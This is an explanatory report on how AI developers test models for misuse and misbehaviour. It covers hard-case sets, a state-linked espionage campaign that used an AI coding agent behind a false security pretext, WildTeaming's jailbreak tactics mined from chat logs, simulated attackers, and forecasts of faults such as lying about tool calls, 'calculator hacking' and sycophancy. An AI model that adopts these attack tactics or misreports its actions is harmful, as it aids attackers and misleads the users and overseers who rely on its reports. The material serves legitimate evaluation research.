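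Anthropic attributes these results to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, sometimes to a degree that felt excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 did worst of the three new models on the old conversations, but it was far less sycophantic than Opus 4.1 in a separate test in which one model played the user for dozens of exchanges. Someone who saw only the separate test would call Opus 4.5 a clear success.

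Anthropic later ran a more selective version of this test on Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It used its privacy-preserving analysis tool to search conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, looking for ones about personal guidance in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Because Anthropic's tests rely on user feedback, they are much better for collecting examples of bad advice than of successful misuse.

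### Turning a threat report into a scenario

A threat report takes more work to reuse, because it describes an attack without reproducing it. In November 2025, Anthropic published an account of an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. The attackers claimed to be security professionals doing authorised defensive work and split the operation into tasks that each looked routine.

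A tester could keep that structure and replace everything else. The scenario would need an invented company, a simulated network, a new cover story and a sequence of small tasks that add up to a break-in. New wording matters because the original account is public, so a later model may have read it in training and could recognise a close copy as a known attack or as a test.

The tester then has to define failure. Security firms legitimately ask for most of the individual tasks, so a grader that judges each step separately might find nothing wrong. A fair test would record how far the model gets before it stops. It would also include a matching case in which the client really has authorised the work, since a model that refuses both versions is useless to defenders.

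Anthropic documented the campaign and its response, which included closing the accounts and improving its detection of similar activity. It didn't publish the attackers' prompts or describe a test set made from the case, so the conversion into a scenario is plausible but undocumented. We also can't estimate from one campaign how common such campaigns are.

### Why the old model looks worse than it is

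Choosing cases because a model failed them biases any comparison with that model. Suppose an old model and a new one are identical, and each fails 10% of 10,000 prompts at random. The old model fails about 1,000, and the developer makes those into a hard-case set. The new model then fails about 100 of them, so it seems ten times better than the old model, which failed them all.

Rerunning the old model reveals the error. It also fails about 100 of the 1,000 prompts the second time, because its first failures were bad luck and the prompts weren't especially difficult. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran older models on their hard-case sets, so their published comparisons avoid this simple form of the error.

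But a rerun isn't enough if the two models have different lasting weaknesses. Suppose each model always fails its own fixed set of 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts, and the two sets overlap only by chance. Both models still fail 10% overall. On a test set made from the old model's failures, the old model fails all 1,000 prompts, while the new one fails about 100. The new model still looks ten times better, however many times both are rerun.

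The general case fits in two expressions. Let p(i) be the old model's chance of failing prompt i, and q(i) the new model's chance. If one failure by the old model puts a prompt in the set, the expected failure rates on that set are:

- old model, rerun: Σ p(i)² / Σ p(i)
- new model: Σ p(i)q(i) / Σ p(i)

Two identical models have the same p and q, so their expected rates match whatever the pattern of failures. If the models differ, the set gives extra weight to prompts that are hard for the old model. The developer can avoid this by comparing both models on prompts chosen without looking at either model's failures, or by searching for each model's failures with equal effort and combining the results. In the example with fixed weak spots, the combined set would have about 1,900 prompts, and each model would fail 1,000 of them.

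OpenAI's Astra card describes a fixed set of jailbreaks assembled from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to break earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of these attacks than Astra did. OpenAI says this is expected given the set's purpose, and that the older models' scores don't represent their performance on real traffic. It had tested the older models again, but the attacks still targeted their particular weaknesses.

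The same problem may affect Anthropic's 36% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic doesn't identify the older models that wrote the self-harm conversations, and it implies that it selected conversations with inappropriate responses. If Opus 4.1 or a close relative wrote many of them, the set contains too many of the cases that Opus 4.1 handles badly. Opus 4.5 also did much better in the artificial conversations, so the improvement is probably real, but the gap of 55 percentage points may exaggerate it.

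### When training aims at the set

Developers also have reason to train on a list of a model's failures. If a developer trains on the test prompts, the score will rise even if the model has learned little beyond those prompts. Developers usually guard against this by training on some of the failures and testing on the rest. Suppose the current model fails 60% of 1,000 hard prompts. The developer trains on 500 and holds back the other 500, and the new model then fails 2% of the first half and 20% of the second. The 20% better reflects how much the model has improved, although it covers only the kinds of failure already in the collection.

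OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) contains two prompt-injection tests of this type. OpenAI took both from the same data it used for training, and it acknowledges that they don't show whether the model can resist new attacks. Six months later, in the Astra card, it retired tests with nearly the same names because recent models had saturated them.

A stronger precaution is to keep all attacks from one source out of training. Half of the prompts in each of OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for Astra came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. Astra's high refusal rates are therefore better evidence of general resistance than a score on attacks from sources used in training would be. The comparison with older models is still unfair, however, because the prompts were aimed at those models.

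Overfitting can also happen without training on the prompts. If a team tries twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best score on the hard-case set, it will tend to pick a version that happens to suit those prompts, especially if the set is small.

Training against a measured fault can still bring a real improvement. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses to production-like conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages likely to draw flattery, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model, a drop of about 64%. This improvement is believable because OpenAI also checked random samples of responses in early trials with real users, where sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

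### Regressions, worst cases and rates

Hard-case sets are most useful for catching regressions, where a new model does worse than its predecessor on a known problem. On the Production Benchmarks, GPT-5's faster model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate and on sexually exploitative content. OpenAI had researchers read the sexual responses, and they found that the violations were of low severity, which the score alone didn't show. Choosing cases that the old model failed doesn't undermine this use, because it lowers the old model's score and so makes it harder for the new one to look worse.

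These sets also collect rare failures that are worth fixing in their own right. They reveal less about faults nobody has seen, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly lists fixed tests as a way of measuring known risks. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) warn in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that artificial and adversarial prompts can also be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. Taking the conversations from real traffic makes them less recognisable as tests, but choosing only failures keeps the set unrepresentative.

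These test sets don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, although OpenAI has tried to estimate this from a set of hard cases on bias. The set has more than 600 prompts that drew many biased answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. The test measures harmful differences between the answers a model gives to users with typically male and typically female names. OpenAI says it chose prompts about ten times harder than normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the difference in typical use. That works for a new model only if the prompts are still about ten times harder for it. If training halved the bias on those prompts and left it unchanged everywhere else, the estimate would also halve, but ordinary users would see almost no change.

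## Generating new attacks from tactics found in chat logs

A hard-case set contains only requests that people have already made. To create new prompts that still resemble real attacks, a developer can separate the tactic from the request. For example, they can take the fictional story from one user's prompt and use it to frame a different harmful request. The best-known method is WildTeaming, which researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities introduced in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024). The models they attacked are now out of date, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but other researchers still build on the data.

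### How WildTeaming finds tactics

The team started with single-turn conversations (one user message and one reply) from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from a website where people try out different chatbots. The team kept only those in which OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged either the message or the reply.

Many flagged messages are undisguised requests. To remove them, the team sent each message to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept it only if a safety classifier judged the response harmful. The model would presumably refuse most undisguised requests, so a message that drew a harmful response probably contained a trick. This step left about 16,850 prompts.

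The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics, such as giving the model a character to play or hiding the request inside another task. They then gave GPT-4 the list and had it analyze all the prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 stated the underlying request plainly, named the known tactics and defined any new ones. It also had to quote the passage where each tactic appeared and explain why the tactic applied.

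GPT-4 labeled 105,438 uses of tactics, or about six per prompt. Many were the same idea in different words, so the team converted the tactics' definitions to embeddings and grouped those that were close together into 5,688 clusters.

That number probably overstates how many separate ways there are to attack a model. GPT-4 had instructions to be exhaustive, and the list of tactics included ordinary features of writing, such as a polite tone. A polite request for an erotic story therefore counts as using a tactic, even if the politeness had no effect. The clusters also overlap. Harmful roles or characters appear in at least three of the five example clusters in the paper.

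LMSYS-Chat-1M produced 2,526 clusters of tactics and WildChat produced 3,903. If the combined total of 5,688 uses the same clusters, only 741 occurred in both logs. Either attackers use a very large number of rare tactics, or GPT-4 seldom describes the same tactic the same way twice. In both cases, a third log would probably add many more clusters.

### Recombining tactics with new requests

WildTeaming writes an attack by drawing several tactics at random and having an attacker model use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. Two classifiers then filter the rewrites. One discards those that have drifted from the original request, and the other discards those that have become so mild that answering them would do little harm.

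The team tested WildTeaming on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set for comparing jailbreaks. The main comparison was with PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps revising its prompt based on the target's replies. Against the June 2023 version of GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded on 79.9% of requests and PAIR on 78.6%. Against Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, the figures were 93.1% and 94.3%. Tactics from real users therefore gave little or no advantage in finding one attack that worked.

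The tactics helped much more in finding several different attacks. The team gave each method 30 tries per request and measured how often it found one, two, three, four and five distinct successful attacks. On GPT-4, those five rates averaged 60.1% for WildTeaming and 44.9% for PAIR. On Vicuna, the averages were 88.1% and 59.5%.

In these experiments, WildTeaming always used one tactic that PAIR also relies on and drew three others at random. When the team let all the tactics vary in a smaller test on Vicuna, WildTeaming scored 80.5% for finding distinct attacks, compared with 56.1% for PAIR. The shared tactic therefore doesn't explain most of WildTeaming's advantage.

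### Training on the results

The team also used WildTeaming to build WildJailbreak, a public dataset of 262,000 prompts with model-written responses. It contains about 50,000 plain harmful requests, 50,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous, 83,000 jailbreaks and 79,000 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The harmless prompts are meant to stop a model from learning to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

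The researchers then trained versions of Llama 2 7B on a general collection of instructions, with and without examples from WildJailbreak. For each version, the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded and the percentage of harmless ones the model refused.

| Training data | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks from forums | WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless look-alikes refused |
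|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 20.8 | 49.7 | 60.4 | 1.6 |
| Collection without refusals | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| Same, plus WildJailbreak | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Same, plus only its harmful prompts | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |

Training on WildJailbreak nearly eliminated successful attacks on the dataset's own test set, but 14% of the forum jailbreaks still worked, down from 66%. The forum result is the better guide to general resistance because those prompts came from a different source than the training data. The drop suggests that the model didn't just learn one generator's style.

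The model trained without the harmless prompts (last row) resisted WildJailbreak attacks best, but it refused more than half of the harmless look-alikes. Training on the full mixture had little effect on general ability. One benchmark score fell from 75.9 to 74.6, and another rose from 5.84 to 6.29.

### What later researchers did with the data

Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) took 912 strategies from WildJailbreak and applied each one to the same 125 harmful requests, producing 114,000 prompts. Six models voted on which of 14 kinds of cyberattack each request belonged to, so that the team could rank strategies for malware separately from those for phishing.

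The team then scored each prompt on how much of the original meaning it kept and how harmful a classifier rated it. The score peaks at a similarity of about 0.57 and a harm probability of about 0.43, which favours prompts that keep the request recognisable without looking openly dangerous. Prompts in the two best tiers became training data for new attack generators. The score doesn't take a target model's answer into account, so a high-scoring prompt can still fail against a particular model.

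Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the dataset for defence in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*. They stored 50,000 of its plain harmful requests with suitable refusals. When a new message arrives, software finds the most similar stored examples and places them before the message, so the model has refusals to imitate. In a preliminary test on three small models, four examples of a new attack were enough to bring its average success rate below 10%.

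Chen and colleagues use "in-the-wild" in their title to mean any newly discovered attack. They simulated such attacks with two published jailbreaks and a translation trick rather than drawing them from chat logs, and GPT-4 wrote the 50,000 stored requests. Their study is therefore evidence about how quickly a defence can adapt to a new attack once it is known, but not much about what real users try.

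### How much of the original distribution survives

The selection steps change the mix of tactics before any rewriting begins. If tactic a makes up a share q(a) of attacks in the log, the classifier flags a fraction f(a) of those attacks, and the weak model falls for a fraction w(a) of the flagged ones, then its share of the surviving prompts is

q(a)f(a)w(a) / Σ q(b)f(b)w(b),

where the sum runs over all tactics.

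For example, suppose role-play and coded language are equally common in a log. If the classifier flags 80% of the role-play and half of what it flags works on the weak model, 40% of the role-play remains. If the classifier flags 20% of the coded messages and a quarter of those work, 5% remain. The remaining set then has eight role-play messages for every coded one.

Checking replies as well as prompts helps catch disguised requests that drew openly harmful replies. But the collection still misses attacks in which both the prompt and the reply looked harmless. It also misses attacks that develop over several messages, because the team used only single-turn conversations.

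Filtering with a weak model tends to discard attacks that threaten only stronger models. Some jailbreaks put a request into a code or an unusual format that only a capable model can read, and a small model that can't decode the request can't give a harmful answer to it. The filter also keeps plain requests that the small model failed to refuse, even though they contain no trick.

Sexual role-play is common among the mined tactics, partly because many people ask chatbots for erotica and partly because classifiers detect explicit text more easily than a carefully worded question about fraud. The proportions of the surviving prompts alone can't show how much each effect contributes.

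Recombination then removes the link between tactics and goals. In real logs, a user who wants an erotic story is likely to invent a character, while one who wants malware is more likely to claim to be a security researcher. WildTeaming can pair either tactic with either request. The requests came from HarmBench or GPT-4, so the simulated attacks don't reflect how often real users pursued each goal.

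Most of the combinations are also new. For the training data, the team drew two to seven tactics at a time from the 500 most common clusters. There are about 2.6 billion ways to choose four clusters from 500, so only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations can appear in the logs. The team also removed many prompts with common openings to make the set more varied.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* generated about 12,000 attacks for its test set and kept 2,000 that each broke at least one of several weak models. By the paper's own account, its prompts "do not fully resemble in-the-wild user queries".

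### Sampling tactics evenly or by frequency

A tester who has a list of tactics must still decide how often to use each one. Hossain and colleagues gave every tactic the same number of prompts, so one that a single person tried once counted as much as one that appeared throughout the logs. The table shows how much this choice can matter in a hypothetical log of 1,000 attacks, each using a single tactic.

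| Tactic | Attacks in the log | Share of test, by frequency | Share of test, uniform | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 700 | 70% | 1.9% | 2% |
| False professional pretext | 250 | 25% | 1.9% | 4% |
| 50 rare tactics, seen once each | 50 | 5% | 96.2% | 20% |
| **Expected overall success** | | **3.4%** | **19.3%** | |

A test of 520 prompts drawn by frequency would include only about 26 that used rare tactics and would probably miss about 30 of the 50 rare tactics. Sampling tactics uniformly would test each one ten times.

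Weighting the uniform test's results by frequency, as in the earlier two-tactic example, brings the expected result back to 3.4%. But role-play would carry 70% of the weight with only ten tests. A single lucky success would put its measured rate at 10% and add seven percentage points to the forecast, so common tactics also need plenty of tests.

The WildTeaming team could set the weights by counting how often each cluster occurred among its 16,850 prompts, but the flag and the weak model had already distorted those counts. A developer with its own traffic could get better weights for common tactics by labeling the tactics in a random sample of conversations.

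### Jailbreak forums and attack games

Some collections take prompts from forums where attackers gather, which avoids having to find attackers among ordinary conversations. The best-known forum collection is *Do Anything Now*, which Shen and colleagues published in 2023 using prompts from platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Researchers don't need a moderation classifier to identify these prompts as attacks, because people shared them to be used as attacks.

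WildTeaming ran its extraction on 666 prompts from this forum collection. GPT-4 found 6.6 tactics per prompt, slightly more than the 6.3 it found in the chat logs, and the prompts produced 510 clusters. WildTeaming concluded that the logs contain a richer set of tactics because they produced 5,688 clusters, but the logs also supplied 25 times as many prompts. The forum collection produced more clusters per prompt, but that comparison favors the smaller collection, because the first prompts in any collection add new tactics fastest. A better test would draw 666 prompts at random from the logs and count their clusters.

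Forums have their own selection effects. People post prompts that impressed them, and the popular ones are often long templates that a reader can fill with any request. Someone who gets what they want by simply asking has no reason to post. One post might also represent thousands of uses or none, so the number of posts using a tactic is a poor measure of how many people use it against a deployed model.

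Public attack games provide another kind of record. In Tensor Trust, players write instructions to protect an imaginary bank account and try to get past other players' defences with their own prompts. In HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, entrants tried to make a model print a fixed phrase. Games like these can record failed attempts and each player's full sequence of attempts, both of which forums rarely preserve.

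Everyone who plays a prompt-hacking game is an attacker, but the rules affect how they attack. HackAPrompt gave higher scores for shorter prompts, so players had a reason to cut the long stories common in forum jailbreaks. They also had to make the model print a phrase, which requires much less of it than writing working malware. Players don't risk losing an account, and a prize may keep them trying long after an ordinary user would have stopped.

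A game's tactics may therefore be worth adding to a test, but its success rates and numbers of attempts are poor estimates of those in real misuse. Forum prompts can also supply useful tactics. Of these sources, though, only chat logs record attackers pursuing their own goals on an ordinary product.

### Simulated users

WildTeaming writes each attack as a single message, but a real attacker can read a refusal and try something else. Testers therefore use a user simulator, a model that receives a goal and the conversation so far, then writes the next user message. Replaying the attacker's original messages isn't enough, because a new model may reply differently and make the next original message irrelevant.

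The simplest way to simulate a user is to tell an ordinary chat model to act as one. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that this works badly because developers have trained such models to be helpful, clear and thorough. Real users make mistakes, leave things out and change their requests as they go.

The researchers instead trained their simulator, UserLM, on chat logs. They took about 384,000 English conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted, without the details. UserLM learned to predict the user's messages rather than the assistant's, using only the summary for the first message and both the summary and the conversation so far for later ones. It also learned to predict when users leave. The researchers kept all of each user's conversations in the same part of the data, so the test included nobody whose writing the model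 had already seen.

The larger version, UserLM-8b, came closer to real users than GPT-4o on several measures:

- The variety of words in its opening messages scored 94.6, compared with 94.0 for people and 74.4 for GPT-4o.
- A detector of AI-written text gave its messages an average score of 80% for human authorship. Real messages scored 90% and GPT-4o's 3%.
- It stayed in the user's role in 94% of tests in which the assistant asked the user to answer the user's own question. GPT-4o did so in 39%, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in 80%.
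- It kept to its original goal in 95% of tests in which the assistant suggested doing something else, compared with 71% for GPT-4o.

The choice of simulator also changed how capable the assistant seemed. GPT-4o, acting as the assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks, scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b revealed less of the information needed and often added its own demands. Real users do both, but a simulator can do them more often than real users would. The paper presents the lower score as more realistic, but the study included no people doing the same tasks.

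### How far simulated users differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, supplied the missing comparison with people, though for customer service. They gave 451 participants and 31 simulators the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same AI agent answering both. Their score out of 100 combined measures of how users wrote, shared information, asked for clarification, reacted to errors and rated the agent, along with how often the agent succeeded. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

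The simulators were generally too easy to deal with. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also gave too much information at once and complained less than people did when the agent made a mistake. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on this test. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b and the three other models specially trained to imitate people than with real participants. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following detailed instructions. Their result makes the fall to 57.4% in the earlier study weaker evidence of realism, since an incompetent simulator can also make an assistant fail.

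Making a simulator more realistic through its instructions is also hard. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions to correct the differences they had found. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a subset of 50 tasks.

Averages can hide differences among real users. For example, a simulator could match their average message length by always writing messages of about that length. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares whole distributions. A model described how each user behaved, such as how they made requests and responded to answers, and software sorted real and simulated users into 500 groups by behaviour. The researchers then compared the share of real users in each group with the share of simulated users.

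The team used 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing to test 24 simulators. On its main measure, where lower is better, two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulator scored 0.246 on coding. UserLM-8b had the best writing score, 0.411, but its training data overlaps with the test data. The best writing score from a model without that overlap was 0.466.

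This method can distinguish a simulator that leaves out common behaviour from one that produces behaviour real users rarely show. It also revealed differences that simpler comparisons missed. When Mehri and colleagues compared only the text of the conversations, every simulator looked close to real users because the conversations covered the same subjects. Combining two simulators that behaved differently brought the mix of behaviour closer to that of real users than either simulator did alone.

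Results for some simulators differed sharply between the two 2026 studies. HumanLM-opinion nearly matched the best model on coding in one study, but it scored 46.9 in the customer-service study, the lowest score in that paper's main table. A simulator that imitates people well in one setting may therefore fail in another, so testers need evidence from the setting they are simulating.

Another model's judgment of realism is a poor substitute for that evidence. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an AI judge gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851 and a reference set of dialogues 0.772. The paper attributes the difference partly to longer conversations and more cooperative, wordy users, and warns against concluding that the simulated users were more human. The judge gave higher scores for some habits that Zhou and colleagues found unrealistic.

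### From simulated users to simulated attackers

A simulated attacker works much the same way, but its goal is harmful. A tester gives it a request, perhaps with a tactic from a chat log, and a limit on the number of messages. After each reply, a grader checks whether the attack has succeeded. If it hasn't, the attacker reads the reply and writes another message. PAIR follows a similar loop, but it revises one prompt instead of holding a conversation.

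Methods like PAIR keep trying until they succeed or run out of attempts, but a simulated attacker used for forecasting needs to give up as often as real people do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a user tries again after each refusal with probability c, the chance of eventual success is p / (1 − c(1 − p)), provided the attempts are independent. With p = 5% and c = 50%, that is about 9.5%. With the same p, an attacker that keeps trying until it succeeds or reaches 20 attempts succeeds about 64% of the time.

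Simulators built from ordinary chat models could err in the opposite direction, making the model under test look safer than it is. GPT-4o accepted the assistant's change of subject in 29% of the tests by Naous and colleagues, and an attacker who does that after a refusal isn't very persistent. A simulator that gives all its information at once might also state a harmful aim that a real attacker would hide or reveal gradually. Safety training may make the simulator soften its requests or refuse to play the attacker.

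UserLM might make a more convincing attacker because Naous and colleagues built it from a model that had probably received no safety training, and they expect it to produce toxic language more readily. But it learned from a general population of users talking to 2023 and 2024 versions of ChatGPT. Only a small minority of such users are attackers, and UserLM's training doesn't specifically reward it for imitating attackers well.

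The studies by Naous, Mehri, Zhou and their colleagues concern ordinary tasks such as programming, writing or changing a flight. None compares simulated attackers with real ones, so their scores don't measure how realistic a simulated attacker is.

These methods could be adapted to test whether simulated attackers behave like real ones. A developer could take confirmed cases of misuse from its logs, keep some of the users out of the simulator's training data, and give the simulator those users' goals. It could then compare how often real and simulated attackers leave, reword the request, change tactics or ask for something less harmful after a refusal. Comparing two groups of real attackers would show how much difference to expect by chance. For a fair comparison, the real and simulated attackers would need to face the same model.

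Paid volunteers would be easier to recruit, but they would be playing a role, like the participants in the customer-service study. Logs record people who actually wanted the answer, but often don't show what those people did next. An attacker who seems to have given up may have continued from another account or on another company's model, so a simulator that matched the logs perfectly could still stop too soon.

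## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Even the best simulated users behave differently from real ones. Deployment simulation avoids this problem by reusing what real users typed. The developer takes past conversations with an older model, removes a reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published OpenAI's tests of the method. The tests included forecasts for GPT-5.4, which they compared with real traffic after its release.

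### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Software picks user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with a deployed model, Y. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix) and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate model, X, writes the next response in a copy of the product's environment.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
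4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each kind and counts how often each one occurs.
5. If the developer releases X, the same graders label X's real traffic, and the team compares the results with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the share of responses that show a given fault when model X answers conversation prefixes from model Y's deployment. They write r(X) for the real rate after X is released. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was r(5.4 → 5.2), because GPT-5.2 was the previous model in the series.

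The software samples messages rather than people, so someone who sends forty messages trying to get a model to comply counts for more than someone who gives up after one. The prefix also keeps Y's earlier replies, so X sometimes has to continue a conversation in which Y has already complied.

X writes only one response to each prefix. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates. But a single response can't show whether the user would have accepted X's refusal or tried again.

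### The conversations and the 20 faults

The data consisted of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all in their "Thinking" versions. The team used only conversations from users who allow data sharing and left out products such as Enterprise, Codex and the API, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. A separate experiment applied the method to Codex.

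The team tracked 20 faults. Eleven are kinds of forbidden or unsafe content, such as hate, help with violent crime and responses that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine are kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the result of a tool call or claiming that unfinished work is done. One is calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search.

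GPT-5 graded the responses. When checking for misaligned behaviour, it also read the tested model's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). The "fabricated facts" category depends on this because it covers only claims that the tested model's reasoning indicates are untrue.

### Predicting whether a fault will become more common

The team compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first assumes that each fault will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The second uses OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, a set of hard cases that the study calls Challenging Prompts. If a new model fails more of the hard prompts about hate than its predecessor did, this method predicts that hateful output will rise.

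Challenging Prompts covers nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three changes of model. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. None of the four models had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the set predicted no change each time, which the team counted as wrong. In the other 10 cases, the simulation was right 9 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times. Much of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from this one category, although the set did fail to detect changes in extremist output.

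Hard-case scores can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the score on hate fell from 94.3% to 86.8%. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies permit such translation.

The simulation had no advantage in predicting small changes. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 and Challenging Prompts in 9, little better than chance. Before a release, the developer doesn't know which rates will change a lot, so it can't tell which predictions the 92% figure applies to.

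Only four of the 13 large changes involved GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two right. The other nine came from earlier releases, which the team analysed after the fact.

### Predicting how common a fault will be

A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how common a fault will be. The table shows eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in faults per 100,000 responses.

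| Fault | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
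| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The forecast for violent wrongdoing (helping with violent crime) matched the observed rate to the last published digit. The forecast for lying about tools is more impressive, because the rate tripled and the simulation predicted almost all of the increase.

For extremism, the simulation correctly predicted a rise but underestimated its size. If the team replayed about 200,000 prefixes, one for each GPT-5.2 conversation in the data, then the simulated rate of 1.3 per 100,000 means the graders flagged only two or three responses. At the real rate they would have flagged about nine, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

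The calculator-hacking forecast was 21 times too low and implied that the fault would become rarer, but the fault became three times as common. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, the nine with the largest errors were all underestimates. In a safety forecast, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because the developer releases the model expecting fewer faults than users will encounter.

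OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its forecasts. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same gives almost exactly the same median error as the forecasts, and a worst error of a factor of about 5, compared with 21 for the forecasts.

The team also reports a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and observed rates, over 60 pairs (20 categories for each of three models). Using logarithms keeps the most common faults from dominating the result. But the correlation is high partly because some faults are always far more common than others. In GPT-5.4's traffic, for example, concealed uncertainty was about 50 times as common as extremism. Any forecast that puts the categories in roughly the right order will therefore score well, even if every estimate is three times too low. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation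 is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast.

To compare the forecasts formally, the team used the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the real count is if the forecast is correct. If graders flag K of N responses and the forecast rate is p, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)],

and lower is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of GPT-5.2's old rates. The test gave p = 0.66, so it provides no evidence that the simulation was better than assuming no change.

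This score gives common faults much more weight than rare ones. The 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts counts about 40 times as much as the 3.5-fold error on extremism. If fabricated facts were excluded, the simulation would have had the better average. A developer more worried about extremism than about fabricated facts might prefer a different score, but Williams and colleagues had committed to this one in advance.

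The simulation beat the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. Selecting large changes favours the simulation, because it guarantees that the old rates are wrong by at least that factor. Still, the reason to run a simulation is to detect changes, which can't be done from the old rates alone.

### The amended preregistration

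On 6 March 2026, the team filed a preregistration, a dated record of predictions and scoring rules that stops researchers from adjusting either to fit the results. On 20 April, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.4, the team improved the simulation and filed new forecasts. It kept the same categories, scoring rule, tests and two weeks of real traffic from March.

According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. If so, the team made the new forecasts after the release but without having seen the results. Outsiders can't check this, because the traffic was on OpenAI's own servers.

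After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. It had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and the correction made them more accurate. It had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The wrong figure made the old rates look like a poor guide to GPT-5.4, whose real rate was 322.3.

The table gives each stage's p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the two forecasts were equally good.

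| Forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's old rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Improved simulation, 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team calculated these values by taking the difference between the two forecasts' scores in each category and reversing the signs in every possible combination. Nine categories give 512 combinations, and 24 of them favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the original signs did, which gives 24/512 = 0.047. The simulation beat Challenging Prompts in 6 of the 9 categories.

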